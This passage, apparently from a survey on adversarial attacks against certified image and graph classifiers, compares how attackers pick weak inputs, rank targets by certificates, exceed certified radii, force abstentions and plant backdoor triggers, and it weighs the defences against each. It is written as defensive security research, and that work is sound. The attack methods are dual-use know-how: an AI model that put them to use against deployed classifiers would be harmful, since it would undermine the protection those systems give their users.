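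Nanda and colleagues reduced the gap between groups by adding a training penalty on the difference between the groups' shares of robust inputs. This penalty also falls if the stronger group becomes less robust, which helps only attackers who are restricted to that group. A defender who cares about security should therefore track the robustness of the weakest relevant group and treat the gap as secondary.

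Classes that are equally robust overall can also contain groups that are not. In the simple model for which Nanda and colleagues could calculate exact distances, UTKFace photographs showed a clear gap by race but not by gender. In a second face dataset, the age classes differed noticeably, while men and women differed only slightly. A classifier could thus certify 95% of cat photographs and 95% of dog photographs, yet hardly any photographs of cats at night. An attacker who noticed this could choose night photographs of cats without needing any certificates.

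## Attack experiments in which the attacker chooses its targets

The bounds on selection assume that an attacker can find a classifier's weak inputs. Between 2019 and 2024, several research groups published experiments testing how easily attackers can do this. The classifiers are now old, so their accuracies are mostly of historical interest. The comparisons between attackers who select inputs and attackers who don't should remain more relevant, because both faced the same classifier.

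### Natural errors found by filtering

The simplest attack by selection is to look for photographs that the classifier gets wrong and submit them unchanged. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected such photographs in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded user-labelled pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, and showed ten crops of each picture to two ResNet-50 networks. They discarded a picture if a network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one mistake could appear, and checked by eye that the remaining pictures were clear and showed only one class. The resulting test set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

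Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs, of which 8,925 (11%) passed the filter. An attacker with the same networks and pool could therefore use only pictures that fool both networks, which is a selection factor of about 9. Some of the 8,925 were presumably blurry or mislabeled by users, which would make them useless to many attackers. The researchers picked 80 clear ones by hand and say they could have found hundreds more with more time.

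A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled only 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on standard test images from the same classes. The ImageNet-A photographs were selected because they fooled two similar networks, so the low score shows that errors found on one network carry over to another, not how often the network errs in general. An attacker can therefore find natural images that a public network misclassifies and submit them to a target they have never queried.

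The errors transferred less fully to networks of a different design. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, classified 28.2% of the photographs correctly, while the researchers estimate human accuracy at about 90%. An adversarially trained network scored 1.68%, slightly below the ordinary one. Its training made it less sensitive to small perturbations, but these photographs had not been perturbed.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) compares ImageNet-A with other hard test sets, such as ObjectNet, for which crowd workers photographed objects with controlled backgrounds and viewpoints. Mainstream networks did even worse on ImageNet-A, as one would expect, because its images were selected for being misclassified.

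Hendrycks and colleagues could not have built ImageNet-A from the original ImageNet test photographs, because there are so few that some classes would have had no pictures left after the filter. A tester could therefore find no such failures in a class where an attacker with tens of thousands of photographs finds many. Part of the difference comes from the source, since ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple close-ups, but a real attacker is not limited to the tester's source.

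An attacker may not need a network for the search. After looking at tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers noticed that the networks associate snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Someone who knows this can photograph an object against a misleading background and have a fair chance of causing an error.

In certified test-set scores, all of these errors have a radius of zero.

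### Weighting a test towards vulnerable images

In the attack experiment mentioned earlier, Zeng and colleagues combined selection with perturbation. They measured accuracy twice on CIFAR-10 test images perturbed in the same way. Accuracy was 53.38% when they counted every image equally and 19.78% when they gave vulnerable images more weight, so the whole drop comes from the weights.

They measure vulnerability by the margin m, which is the network's probability for the correct label minus its highest probability for any wrong label. They take the margin after the perturbation, so a negative margin means that the attack has succeeded. Each image gets a weight of e^(−αm), where a larger α represents an attacker who selects more strongly. The 19.78% is for α = 2. With three invented images, the weights would be:

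| Margin after the attack | Network's answer | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | correct | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.1 | correct | 0.82 | 19% |
| −0.6 | wrong | 3.32 | 76% |

The network gets two of the three images right, an ordinary accuracy of 67%, but its weighted accuracy is only 24%.

Weighted accuracy is the share of the weight on images that the network still gets right, so a result of 19.78% means that 80% of the weight fell on images it gets wrong after the perturbation. Many of these were wrong before the perturbation too. The network mislabels 17% of the unperturbed test images, which is more than a third of the 47% it gets wrong under attack. If every failed image had the same weight, these natural errors would hold 29% of the total weight. They probably hold more, because their margins are likely to be among the most negative.

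A well-informed attacker would be more selective than this weighting. At α = 2, the attacker still puts a fifth of the effort into images that withstand the attack. An attacker who knew the outcomes in advance would skip those images and succeed every time, which requires a selection factor of only 2.1.

Zeng and colleagues then retrained their networks with the same image weights, so that training concentrated on vulnerable images. They present this as a defence against attackers who choose their targets. The table shows results for the strongest weighting they tested, α = 2.

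| Test set | Images that fail under attack, before and after retraining | Weighted accuracy, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.6% / 45.9% | 19.8% / 23.6% |
| MNIST | 4.4% / 4.8% | 52.2% / 66.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 72.1% / 71.8% | 15.3% / 17.8% |

On MNIST, weighted accuracy rose by almost 15 points even though slightly more digits failed, because the weight depends on how confident the network is in its errors. If retraining moves a failed image's margin from −0.6 to −0.2, its weight drops from 3.3 to 1.5, but the attack on it still succeeds. Most of the 3.8-point improvement on CIFAR-10 has the same cause, with the reduction in failures accounting for only about half a point.

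The improvement also depended on the attack. With α = 1, retraining raised weighted accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.4% to 36.4% under the standard attack, but only from 25.6% to 25.7% under an attack that directly targets the margin. The retrained networks were therefore hardly safer against an attacker who chooses which inputs to attack and only needs to cause an error. Certified accuracy counts each input as either safe or unsafe at the claimed radius, so it does not rise when a network merely makes its errors less confidently.

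### Ranking starting images to save queries

An attacker who can only query the target may have to pay for each query, and many queries may attract attention. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) asked how many fewer queries such an attacker needs if it starts with the easiest images. In their experiments, the target returns its score for every label, and the attacker wants to succeed on a certain number of images from a pool. The target labels every image in the pool correctly at the start, so there are no natural errors to exploit.

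One experiment compared two attackers on an adversarially trained network, using a pool of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The unselective attacker took images in random order and worked on each until the attack succeeded or had used 4,000 queries. The selective attacker first submitted every image once, then started with those where the correct label led by the smallest margin.

| Order of attack | Queries for 10 successes | Queries for 100 successes |
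|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,005 | 261,883 |
| Smallest lead first | 1,070 | 3,502 |
| True order of difficulty, known only afterwards | 34 | 2,002 |

Ranking reduced the number of queries needed for ten successes by 96%, to 1,070. The ranking itself used 1,000 of these, and the attacks used the other 70.

This comparison overstates the benefit of ranking, because the random attacker uses about 84% of its queries on the 36% of images where the attack fails, at 4,000 queries each. The 100 easiest images needed only 20 queries each on average. By a rough estimate, an attacker who took images in random order but gave up on each after 50 queries would need about 5,000 queries for ten successes. Compared with this attacker, ranking reduces the number of queries about fivefold.

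An attacker who owns networks similar to the target can rank the images without querying the target. In experiments by Suya and colleagues, the attacker altered each image so that it fooled the attacker's own networks, then submitted each altered copy to the target once. About 10% of the copies fooled the target. Reaching ten successes took about 101 queries in random order, and about 20 when the attacker started with the images on which its own networks were easiest to fool.

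The paper compares the 20 queries with 24,054 for an attacker who works exhaustively on each image before moving to the next. Most of the difference comes from submitting each prepared copy once and moving on, while ranking again contributes a factor of about five.

Ranking was less reliable on ImageNet, where the attacker had a pool of 100 photographs and had to produce one particular wrong label for each. When the attacker ranked the original photographs by the target's scores, the first success took more queries than in random order (32,490 versus 22,178), but ten successes took fewer (257,594 versus 421,365). Suya and colleagues suspect that networks overfit to natural photographs, which would make the score on an unaltered photograph a poor guide to how hard it is to attack.

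Results improved when the attacker ranked the prepared copies that had failed at the first attempt, again by the target's scores. Ten successes then took 78,844 queries, compared with 285,855 for an attacker who took the prepared copies in random order and worked on each exhaustively. By the paper's averages, submitting every copy once and then continuing in random order would take roughly 218,000 queries, so ranking accounts for about two-thirds of the saving.

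These savings make a query limit less effective. A limit of 1,000 queries would almost always stop the exhaustive random attacker on CIFAR-10 before the tenth success, because a single image that resists the attack can use up the whole limit. The attacker with similar networks would have about a hundred successes under the same limit. A defender who sets a query limit should therefore calculate it for an attacker who has already ranked the candidates.

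### Certificates as the ranking signal

Suya and colleagues ranked images by ordinary scores. An attacker could instead use certified radii and concentrate on inputs with small ones. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) tests this on graphs. The classifier labels the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, partly from the links between them. The attacker may add or remove links, up to 20% of the original number, and tries to cause as many wrong labels as possible.

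For graphs, the counterpart of the certified radius is the certified perturbation size K, the number of link changes that provably cannot change a node's label. Wang and colleagues compute K by randomized smoothing, using random link additions and removals as the noise. They then multiply each node's contribution to the attacker's objective by 1/(1 + e^K). A node with K = 0 gets a weight of 0.5 and a node with K = 3 gets about 0.05, so the attack directs most of its link changes at nodes with small certificates.

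The table gives the classifier's accuracy on Cora, a citation network, after two evasion attacks and two poisoning attacks. Poisoning attacks tamper with the links before training. Without an attack, the classifier's accuracy was 84%.

| Nodes that get more weight | Evasion attacks | Poisoning attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 74%, 71% | 62%, 68% |
| Random nodes | 77%, 75% | 65%, 72% |
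| Nodes with few links | 72%, 70% | 61%, 66% |
| Nodes far from the centre of the network | 73%, 70% | 60%, 66% |
| Nodes with small certificates | 70%, 66% | 55%, 62% |

Weights based on certificates lowered accuracy by four to seven points more than equal weights did. The reported relative gain was 5.6% to 7.0% for evasion and 10.3% to 12.2% for poisoning. On two other graphs, the reduction was three to nine points. Random weights made the attacks less effective, so unequal weights alone don't explain the improvement. But on Cora, counting links without using any certificates gave one-seventh to one-half of the improvement.

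The attack doesn't seem to need valid certificates. Wang and colleagues estimated K from 200 noisy graphs for evasion and only 20 for poisoning, at 90% confidence, and requiring higher confidence made the attack slightly less effective. They also attacked the ordinary classifier, although K applies only to its smoothed version. The attacker uses K only as a rough indicator of which nodes are close to a change of label.

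Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, apply the same idea to pixels. A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. The attacker has one perturbation budget for the whole image and tries to make the model mislabel as many pixels as possible. They report that giving more weight to pixels with small certified radii can increase the standard attack's reduction in pixel accuracy by 50% in relative terms. They give this figure as an example, so it may be one of their better results. Binghui Wang is an author of both papers, so the second is more an extension of the first than an independent confirmation.

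In both papers the attacker has a fixed graph or image and chooses which parts of it to attack. Unlike separate photographs, these parts share a budget and affect each other. Adding one link, for example, can change the labels of several nodes. Wang and colleagues considered ranking the nodes by K and attacking them one by one, but expected this to be slower and less effective for that reason. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer from a pool of separate photographs doesn't have this problem and could start at the bottom of the ranking. The papers show that certificates can help an attacker allocate effort, but they don't measure how much an attacker choosing among photographs would gain.

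In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use certificates for a different purpose. Their attacker has a given input and wants the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, because smaller perturbations are harder to detect. A certificate gives a radius around the input within which no perturbation changes the answer, so the attacker can skip that region. They report that their attack finds the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduces the median perturbation size by more than 10%. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they attack the certified classifier itself.

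None of that gain comes from selecting inputs, so even an attacker who has to use one particular stop sign could get it. An attacker with a choice of inputs could use radii first to pick an input and then to shorten the perturbation. The combined gain is hard to predict from the separate results, because a certificate rules out the least on the inputs with the smallest radii.

### How well a small radius predicts an easy attack

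An attacker limited to perturbations of size r is guaranteed to lose nothing by skipping every input certified at r, because no attack on those inputs can succeed. If attacks succeed on a fraction a of all inputs, and a fraction C is certified, they succeed on a/(1 − C) of the uncertified ones. In the earlier example, where a tester broke 40 of 100 images and certified 35, skipping the certified images raises the attacker's success rate from 40% to 62%.

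This factor of 1/(1 − C) is 2 when half of the inputs are certified and 100 when 99% are. Certificates therefore help attackers most against the classifiers with the highest certified accuracy, because on a weak classifier an attacker who picks inputs at random soon finds an exploitable one.

An attacker who ranks inputs by certified radius has to assume that inputs with smaller radii are closer to an error. The certificate doesn't guarantee this, since the radius is only a lower bound on the distance to an error. Suppose one image has a certified radius of 0.1 and its nearest error is 2.0 away, while another has a certified radius of 0.3 and its nearest error is 0.35 away. Both certificates are correct, but the attacker would start with the first image even though the second is closer to an error.

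The ranking would be perfect if the true distance were always the same multiple of the certified radius. The attacks by Cohen and colleagues succeeded on only about half of the images at twice the certified radius, which suggests that the multiple varies, although a stronger attack might have shown less variation.

Nanda and colleagues' comparison of groups of inputs is closer to a direct test. Estimates from attacks showed which groups were robust more reliably than certified radii did, although the comparison used a classifier without smoothing, which puts certified radii at a disadvantage. Still, an attacker with a copy of the model may rank candidate inputs better by running a quick trial attack on each one than by using its certified radius.

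Wang and colleagues' improved attacks lowered accuracy further, which is indirect evidence that nodes with small certificates tend to be easier to attack. Wang and colleagues also show that most of the link changes in their attacks were next to nodes with small certificates. This is weaker evidence, because the weights were designed to produce that pattern and would have done so even if those nodes had been no easier to attack.

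Certified radii also cannot rank inputs that all have a radius of zero. An attacker who sees the votes can still rank these inputs by the correct label's share. Vote shares are therefore at least as useful to an attacker as radii, and more useful for the weakest inputs.

With a fixed noise level and a fixed number of votes, the standard radius rises whenever the winner's share of the votes rises, so inputs with a positive radius rank the same by either measure. Qu and colleagues use a version of smoothing that averages the model's confidence over noisy copies instead of counting votes. They calculate a pixel's certified radius from that average, so the radius measures confidence on a different scale.

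It is less clear whether an attacker could do just as well using the network's ordinary confidence on the unaltered input. This takes a single pass through the network, while even a rough certificate takes dozens. Confidence scores worked well for Suya and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and poorly on unaltered ImageNet photographs. If the poor result came from overfitting to natural photographs, as they suspect, confidence averaged over noisy copies of the input might be a better guide. Wang and colleagues compared certificates with random weights, link counts and centrality, but not with confidence, so their table doesn't show whether confidence would do as well.

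An experiment could settle, with moderate effort, whether certificates help an attacker choose targets better than confidence scores do. A researcher would take one smoothed classifier, search for the smallest successful perturbation on each of a few hundred images, and check which of three quantities best predicts its size: the certified radius, the confidence on the unaltered image, or the result of a quick trial attack. The attack of Cullen and colleagues would suit the search, since it looks for the smallest perturbation. If confidence predicted the size as well as the radius did, certificates would reveal little that an attacker could not already see in the scores.

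### Keeping radii secret

Cullen and colleagues conclude that developers should treat certificates as highly confidential, along with the class expectations, which are the shares of noisy copies that receive each label. Hiding only the radius would be pointless, because anyone who knows the noise level can calculate it from these shares.

How much it helps to keep certificates secret depends on what else the attacker has. It doesn't help against an attacker with a copy of the model, who can compute every radius. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the defender has published no certificates and the attackers compute them themselves. For smoothed classifiers, Cullen and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the noise level, but they found that an approximate value is enough, so keeping the exact level secret would not help much either.

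Secrecy is more effective against an attacker who can only query the system. If the system returns only a label, the attacker cannot rank the candidates directly but may be able to rank them on another model. The photographs in ImageNet-A fooled networks that were not used to select them, and Suya and colleagues' attackers tested images on their own networks first to find ones that were easy to attack. In Wang and colleagues' attacks, link changes that cut one graph classifier's accuracy to 63–73% also cut another's to 66–76%.

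Models of the same design are likely to share more weak inputs than models of different designs. Secrecy is therefore likely to help a defender less if they use a well-known public network than if their network is unusual and private.

Reporting only whether an input is certified at radius r, rather than its certified radius, is not necessarily safer. An attacker can still use this single bit to skip every certified input and get the full guaranteed gain of 1/(1 − C). A system that visibly refuses to answer on uncertified inputs reveals the same bit.

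Withholding radii also has drawbacks. A doctor who uses a classifier for skin photographs may want to know that a particular answer is fragile, and a customer may want to check a developer's claims. A developer can meet some of these needs without telling anonymous users the radius of each input. Certified-accuracy curves and class-by-class results show which classes are weak without identifying individual inputs. The developer can also give individual radii to trusted users and outside assessors who agree not to pass them on.

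The experiments provide some support for this compromise. Certificates made attacks on graphs noticeably stronger and modestly shortened perturbations, which is a reason not to give them to everyone. But in Suya and colleagues' experiments, attackers gained from ranking inputs without using certificates. Secrecy may make an attack harder, but a developer who claims robustness against attackers with a choice of inputs should calculate that robustness as if the attackers already had the ranking.

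## Checking the certificate on each input at run time

A system can compute a certificate for each input it receives, instead of relying on an average, and abstain when the certified radius is too small. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) call this online certification in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. Offline certification scores a test set before deployment. Online certification is the main response to attackers who choose weakly certified inputs, because the system abstains on those inputs.

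### Why an accepted attack gains nothing

Suppose an attacker picks a natural input x, changes it by less than ε and submits the result z. The system answers only if the certified radius of z is at least ε. If it does answer, every input less than ε away from z has the same prediction as z. One of those inputs is x, so the perturbation has not changed the prediction.

The proof holds for every x, so it does not matter how the attacker chose x, even if the attacker searched millions of inputs and knows all their radii. The proof does not depend on the number of candidates k, the selection factor M, or the test distribution.

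The check makes the system abstain on some inputs, and on more of them under attack than in ordinary use. With Gaussian smoothing, a perturbation of size ε can reduce the certified radius by up to ε. A natural input therefore needs a radius of ε to get an answer when it is unperturbed, but 2ε to be sure of one under attack. In the CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues for Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, 45.7% of images have a correct label and a radius of at least 0.5, and 23.7% have a radius of at least 1.0. A system that checks for a radius of 0.5 would answer the first group correctly in ordinary use, but an attacker may be able to force it to abstain on almost half of them.

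### Wrong answers that pass the check

The true label isn't available at run time. If the system misclassifies a natural input with high confidence, the check passes and the system returns the wrong label with a certificate.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 77.0% of test images correctly. It labels 58.4% correctly with a certificate at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Out of 1,000 images, the system would answer 584 correctly and abstain on 186 that it would have got right. The classifier mislabels the other 230, but these figures do not determine how many of those wrong labels are certified. The table shows the two extremes and an invented case in which one wrong label in five is certified.

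| Out of 1,000 images | No wrong label certified | One in five certified | All wrong labels certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified and correct | 584 | 584 | 584 |
| Certified and wrong | 0 | 46 | 230 |
| Abstained | 416 | 370 | 186 |
| Wrong share of the answers given | 0% | 7% | 28% |
| Selection factor needed to get only certified wrong answers | impossible | 22 | 4.3 |

In the middle case, the check helps in ordinary operation by lowering the share of wrong answers from 23% to 7%. But an attacker with M = 20 could raise certified wrong answers from 4.6% to 92% of the inputs they submit. The run-time argument still holds for each of these inputs, since the attacker gains nothing by perturbing an input that the model already gets wrong.

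A developer can measure this middle row on a labelled test set with no extra work. Certified accuracy does not show it, because that metric counts both abstentions and certified errors as failures, although an abstention usually does much less harm.

Cullen and colleagues argue more generally that a certificate does not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, because an attacker may already have moved the input well into the region of a wrong label. They conclude that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. This is slightly too strong, since a certificate at radius ε establishes that no perturbation smaller than ε has changed the answer. They accept this for attackers known to stay within the certified size, but in practice nobody can enforce that limit.

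### Perturbations larger than the radius

Two research groups have built attacks that deliberately exceed the certified size. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) look for a perturbation that is large in the ℓ2 norm but still hard to notice. Their Shadow Attack penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall colour shifts and unequal changes to the red, green and blue values, so the perturbation looks like soft shading. The attack also averages its objective over hundreds of noisy copies, so that most of them get the same wrong label and the smoothed classifier issues a certificate.

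The table gives the mean certified radius of natural images, and of attacked images with a wrong label.

| Test set and noise level | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average, but this is false on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten target labels per ImageNet photograph, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

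Requiring a larger radius would stop some of these attacks. If the ImageNet radii at σ = 0.5 roughly follow bell curves with the reported spreads, a threshold of 0.5 would accept about 69% of the natural photographs and 26% of the attacked ones. An attacker who can choose among photographs would pick those where the attack reaches the largest radius, so a 26% acceptance rate would not limit them much.

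*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar results with much smaller perturbations. Its attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of the photograph that most influence the classifier, and follows the outlines of objects so that the changes blend in. In one example, the source photograph has a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changes it by 13.28 and obtains a wrong label with radius 1.14, while GhostCert changes it by 4 and obtains a wrong label with radius 1.23.

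Both certificates are correct. Two certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so the two photographs must be at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 apart, and they are 4 apart. But a distance of 4 is still a small change to a photograph. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, it changes each value by less than 3 of the 255 steps. A check at a radius of 0.5 or 1 therefore leaves out many perturbations that a viewer would not notice.

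GhostCert fooled an ensemble of three smoothed networks on nearly all tested images at σ = 0.25, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. Against a classifier with a diffusion denoiser, it succeeded on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the size of the perturbation. Vo and colleagues used 100 photographs for each classifier and noise level, all correctly classified and certified beforehand, so the attack doesn't need inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. They also asked people which attack's images looked more natural, and 58% to 74% of the choices favoured GhostCert. That comparison does not show how often people would notice either attack.

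### Abstention as a target

Some attackers would be satisfied if the system abstained, because it must then fall back on another way of handling the input, which is usually slower, more expensive or less accurate. If the system abstains on a fraction a of its inputs in ordinary use, an attacker with selection factor M can raise this fraction to min(1, Ma) among the inputs they submit, using only unaltered natural inputs.

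Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per input as c_model + a × c_fallback, and note that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs a day, abstains on 2% of them and sends these to reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each, or 100 minutes a day in total. An attacker who adds 1,000 inputs a day, chosen to be uncertified, increases traffic by 10% but multiplies the reviewing time by six, to 10 hours.

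Other fallbacks can handle the load but give worse answers. Lorenz and colleagues mention simpler models, hand-written rules and, at the extreme, a constant answer. An attacker can then switch to the weaker system by forcing the network to abstain. A malware author who would rather face hand-written rules than the network might do this to evade detection.

Small perturbations can also make the system abstain on inputs it would normally answer. Vo and colleagues observed this as a side effect of attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label. With a single smoothed network at σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of size 2, the classifier abstained on 84% of the attacked photographs. With the same perturbation size, it abstained on only 8% at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1. An attack designed to cause abstentions might cause more, since it only needs to bring the vote close to a tie.

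Lorenz and colleagues study a more powerful attacker, who tampers with training so that a chosen trigger removes the certificate. Their trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of the image. In the indirect attack, the attacker adds a small number of training images that carry the patch and have random labels. The network can't learn a stable answer for images with the patch, so its scores for the different labels stay close together and the certifier fails on those images. In the direct attack, the attacker trains the network to lose its certificates when the patch is present, then supplies the finished network.

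The table shows the share of test images certified at a small radius, measured by the largest change to any pixel. In the poisoned cases, the extra images amount to 1% of the original training set.

| Data, training method and radius | No attack, with patch | Poisoned, without patch | Poisoned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ordinary, 0.02 | 88.3% | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| MNIST digits, trained for certification, 0.02 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
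| MNIST digits, trained for certification, 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, trained for certification, 0.005 | 83.0% | 82.2% | 40.8% |

A tester without the trigger would see almost nothing wrong. The selection bound doesn't help either, because the patch never occurs in the test data and no finite M describes an attacker who uses it.

The reductions of up to 95 percentage points that the paper's abstract attributes to poisoning 1% of the data come from the direct attack. In the version of that attack that produced the figure, the network still labels 98.6% of the patched digits correctly but certifies none of them at radius 0.05. The largest reduction from poisoning was about 85 points, in a separate experiment on the amount of poisoned data.

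The third row of the table may be the worst case for a user, although Lorenz and colleagues treat it as an exception in which the attack fails, because the network keeps its certificates. Accuracy on patched digits averaged 8.8% over the five networks trained this way for different radii, so none of them can have exceeded 44%. With 93.6% of the patched digits certified, at least about half must have received a wrong label with a certificate, and the run-time check would have accepted all of these.

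Existing defences against backdoors did little. Removing the least active three-quarters of the neurons in one layer and retraining raised the certified share of patched digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for digits without the patch. Two detection methods did not detect the backdoor because they look for a trigger that pushes inputs towards one particular label.

Lorenz and colleagues mostly propose requirements for future systems. They want a fallback that can handle the full load, not just occasional difficult cases, and proven limits on how often an attacker can force the system to abstain. For small perturbations, the 2ε rule already gives such a limit, because no perturbation below ε can force an abstention on an input with a radius of 2ε. No similar limit exists for natural inputs that the attacker selects, so the defender has to limit how many abstentions one user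 can cause, or charge for them.

The drawbacks also affect honest users. Anyone who mostly submits images of a weakly certified class, such as the worst class in Jin and colleagues' results, would usually get the fallback or a certified error.

### Networks with an abstain class

Leino and colleagues build the check into the network as an extra output. The network scores the ordinary labels, and the designer has computed a limit on how fast each score can change (a Lipschitz bound). The extra output is the highest score that any other label could reach, relative to the predicted label, after a perturbation of size ε. If this output exceeds the predicted label's score, the network abstains.

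Suppose "cat" scores 5 and "dog" scores 3, and the "cat" score can change by at most 4 points per unit of distance and the "dog" score by at most 3. The extra output is then 3 + (4 + 3)ε. At ε = 0.2 it is 4.4, which is below 5, so the network answers "cat". At ε = 0.3 it is 5.1, so the network abstains. During training, abstaining always counts as an error, so the network learns to keep its scores well apart on the training images.

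They call a network globally robust at ε if it never gives different answers to two inputs within ε of each other, not counting abstentions. They prove that this holds if the network answers only when its label is certified not to change within ε/2 of the input. If it answers two inputs at most ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so all three have the same label.

That guarantee is weaker than the one at the start of this section. Suppose inputs are single numbers and the network predicts A below 0 and B above it. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 1 starts from −0.1, which the network predicts as A, and submits 0.9. A check at radius 0.5 accepts 0.9 and returns B. The network is still globally robust at 1, because it would have abstained on −0.1. But the attacker has turned an A into an accepted B, and an attacker who selects inputs would look for such starting points near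 a boundary. A check at the full radius of 1 abstains on 0.9.

Some abstentions occur because the computed limit on how fast the scores can change is too loose. For the CIFAR-10 network in the first table, a search for steep changes in the scores found none above about 70% of the computed limit. If the true limit is that low, using it would raise the share of inputs both certified and correctly classified from 58% to 64%.

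### The cost of checking every input

The extra output adds almost no computing time, because the designer calculates the limits once after training. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds on an RTX 3080 graphics card. Randomized smoothing took more than ten hours on the same network design, or about 3.7 seconds per image, but it certified 64.2% of the images instead of 58.4%. A service that receives one small image per second would need about four of these cards for smoothing. Park and colleagues cite 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on an older card, so a service that receives one such photograph per second would need 110 of the older cards.

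A run-time check can take much less computation than these figures suggest, because it only has to establish that the radius is at least ε, not how large it is. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.25 requires p_A to be at least 0.69. If 19 noisy copies all agree with a label chosen beforehand, this holds with 99.9% confidence, since 0.69¹⁹ is below 0.001. An input with p_A = 0.99 passes this test 83% of the time. One with p_A = 0.8 has a true radius of 0.42 but nearly always fails, and the system would have to run perhaps 1,000 copies to accept it. A system can run the short test first and the long one only when necessary, as long as the two together stay within the allowed error probability. The average computation per input then depends on the mix of inputs, and an attacker can raise it by submitting inputs that need the long test.

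At the usual confidence, smoothing has up to a 0.1% chance of certifying an input wrongly, so, as Leino and colleagues point out, one should expect a few false certificates in a test set of thousands. The problem is smaller than this for ordinary inputs, because most are not near the threshold ε, and slightly overestimating their radius doesn't change whether they pass. But an attacker can choose an input whose true radius is just below ε. Each attempt then has up to a 0.1% chance of passing, and the attacker can keep trying because the system draws fresh noise every time. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is up to 63%.

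Raising the confidence level barely shrinks the certified radius. With 100,000 copies, σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes for the winner, reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius from 0.632 to 0.628. The probability that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds would then be at most 0.1%.

### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Run-time certificates limit what an attacker gains by perturbing an input, but not what the attacker gains by choosing an input the classifier gets wrong. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) addresses the second problem. It assumes an attacker who knows the classifier fully and may submit any inputs. The system sees a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding which to answer, and may abstain on the rest.

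The batch is necessary because an attacker who finds one input that causes an error can submit it repeatedly. A system that evaluates each input separately will make the same mistake every time, but one that evaluates the batch together can detect the suspicious cluster.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when it finds no such classifier.

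The proof assumes that some classifier of this type is always right. This perfect classifier agrees with h on the training examples, because h makes no errors there. If h were wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the perfect classifier would disagree with h wherever h was wrong, and the search would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new natural inputs, which come from the same distribution.

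With n training examples and a batch of n inputs, the share of wrong answers in the batch and the share of natural inputs rejected are both at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

with probability 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the type of classifier is. For d = 10 and a million examples, the bound is about 2%. For a neural network with a d of a million, getting the bound down to 10% would take roughly 7 billion labelled examples and a batch of the same size, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the image classifiers discussed here.

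A small bound limits how often the attacker succeeds but does not rule out success. A bound of 2% allows up to 20,000 wrong answers in a batch of a million. That limit would hinder a spammer who needs volume, but not someone who needs to get one malicious program past a detector. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best available classifier is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below the order of √η. At η = 1%, that is about 10%.

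The system may have to reject most of what an attacker submits, so its rejection rate has no absolute limit. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if no kind of input appears among the test inputs at more than Λ times its natural frequency, the rejection rate is at most Λ times the rate on natural inputs. This is the selection bound with Λ in place of M and "rejected" in place of "uncertified". A system that rejects 0.1% of natural inputs would reject at most 2% of inputs from an attacker with M = 20.

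Because the method has to wait for a batch, it can't be used for tasks such as driving that need an immediate answer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest applying it afterwards, for example in a daily review of images that a filter has already let through.

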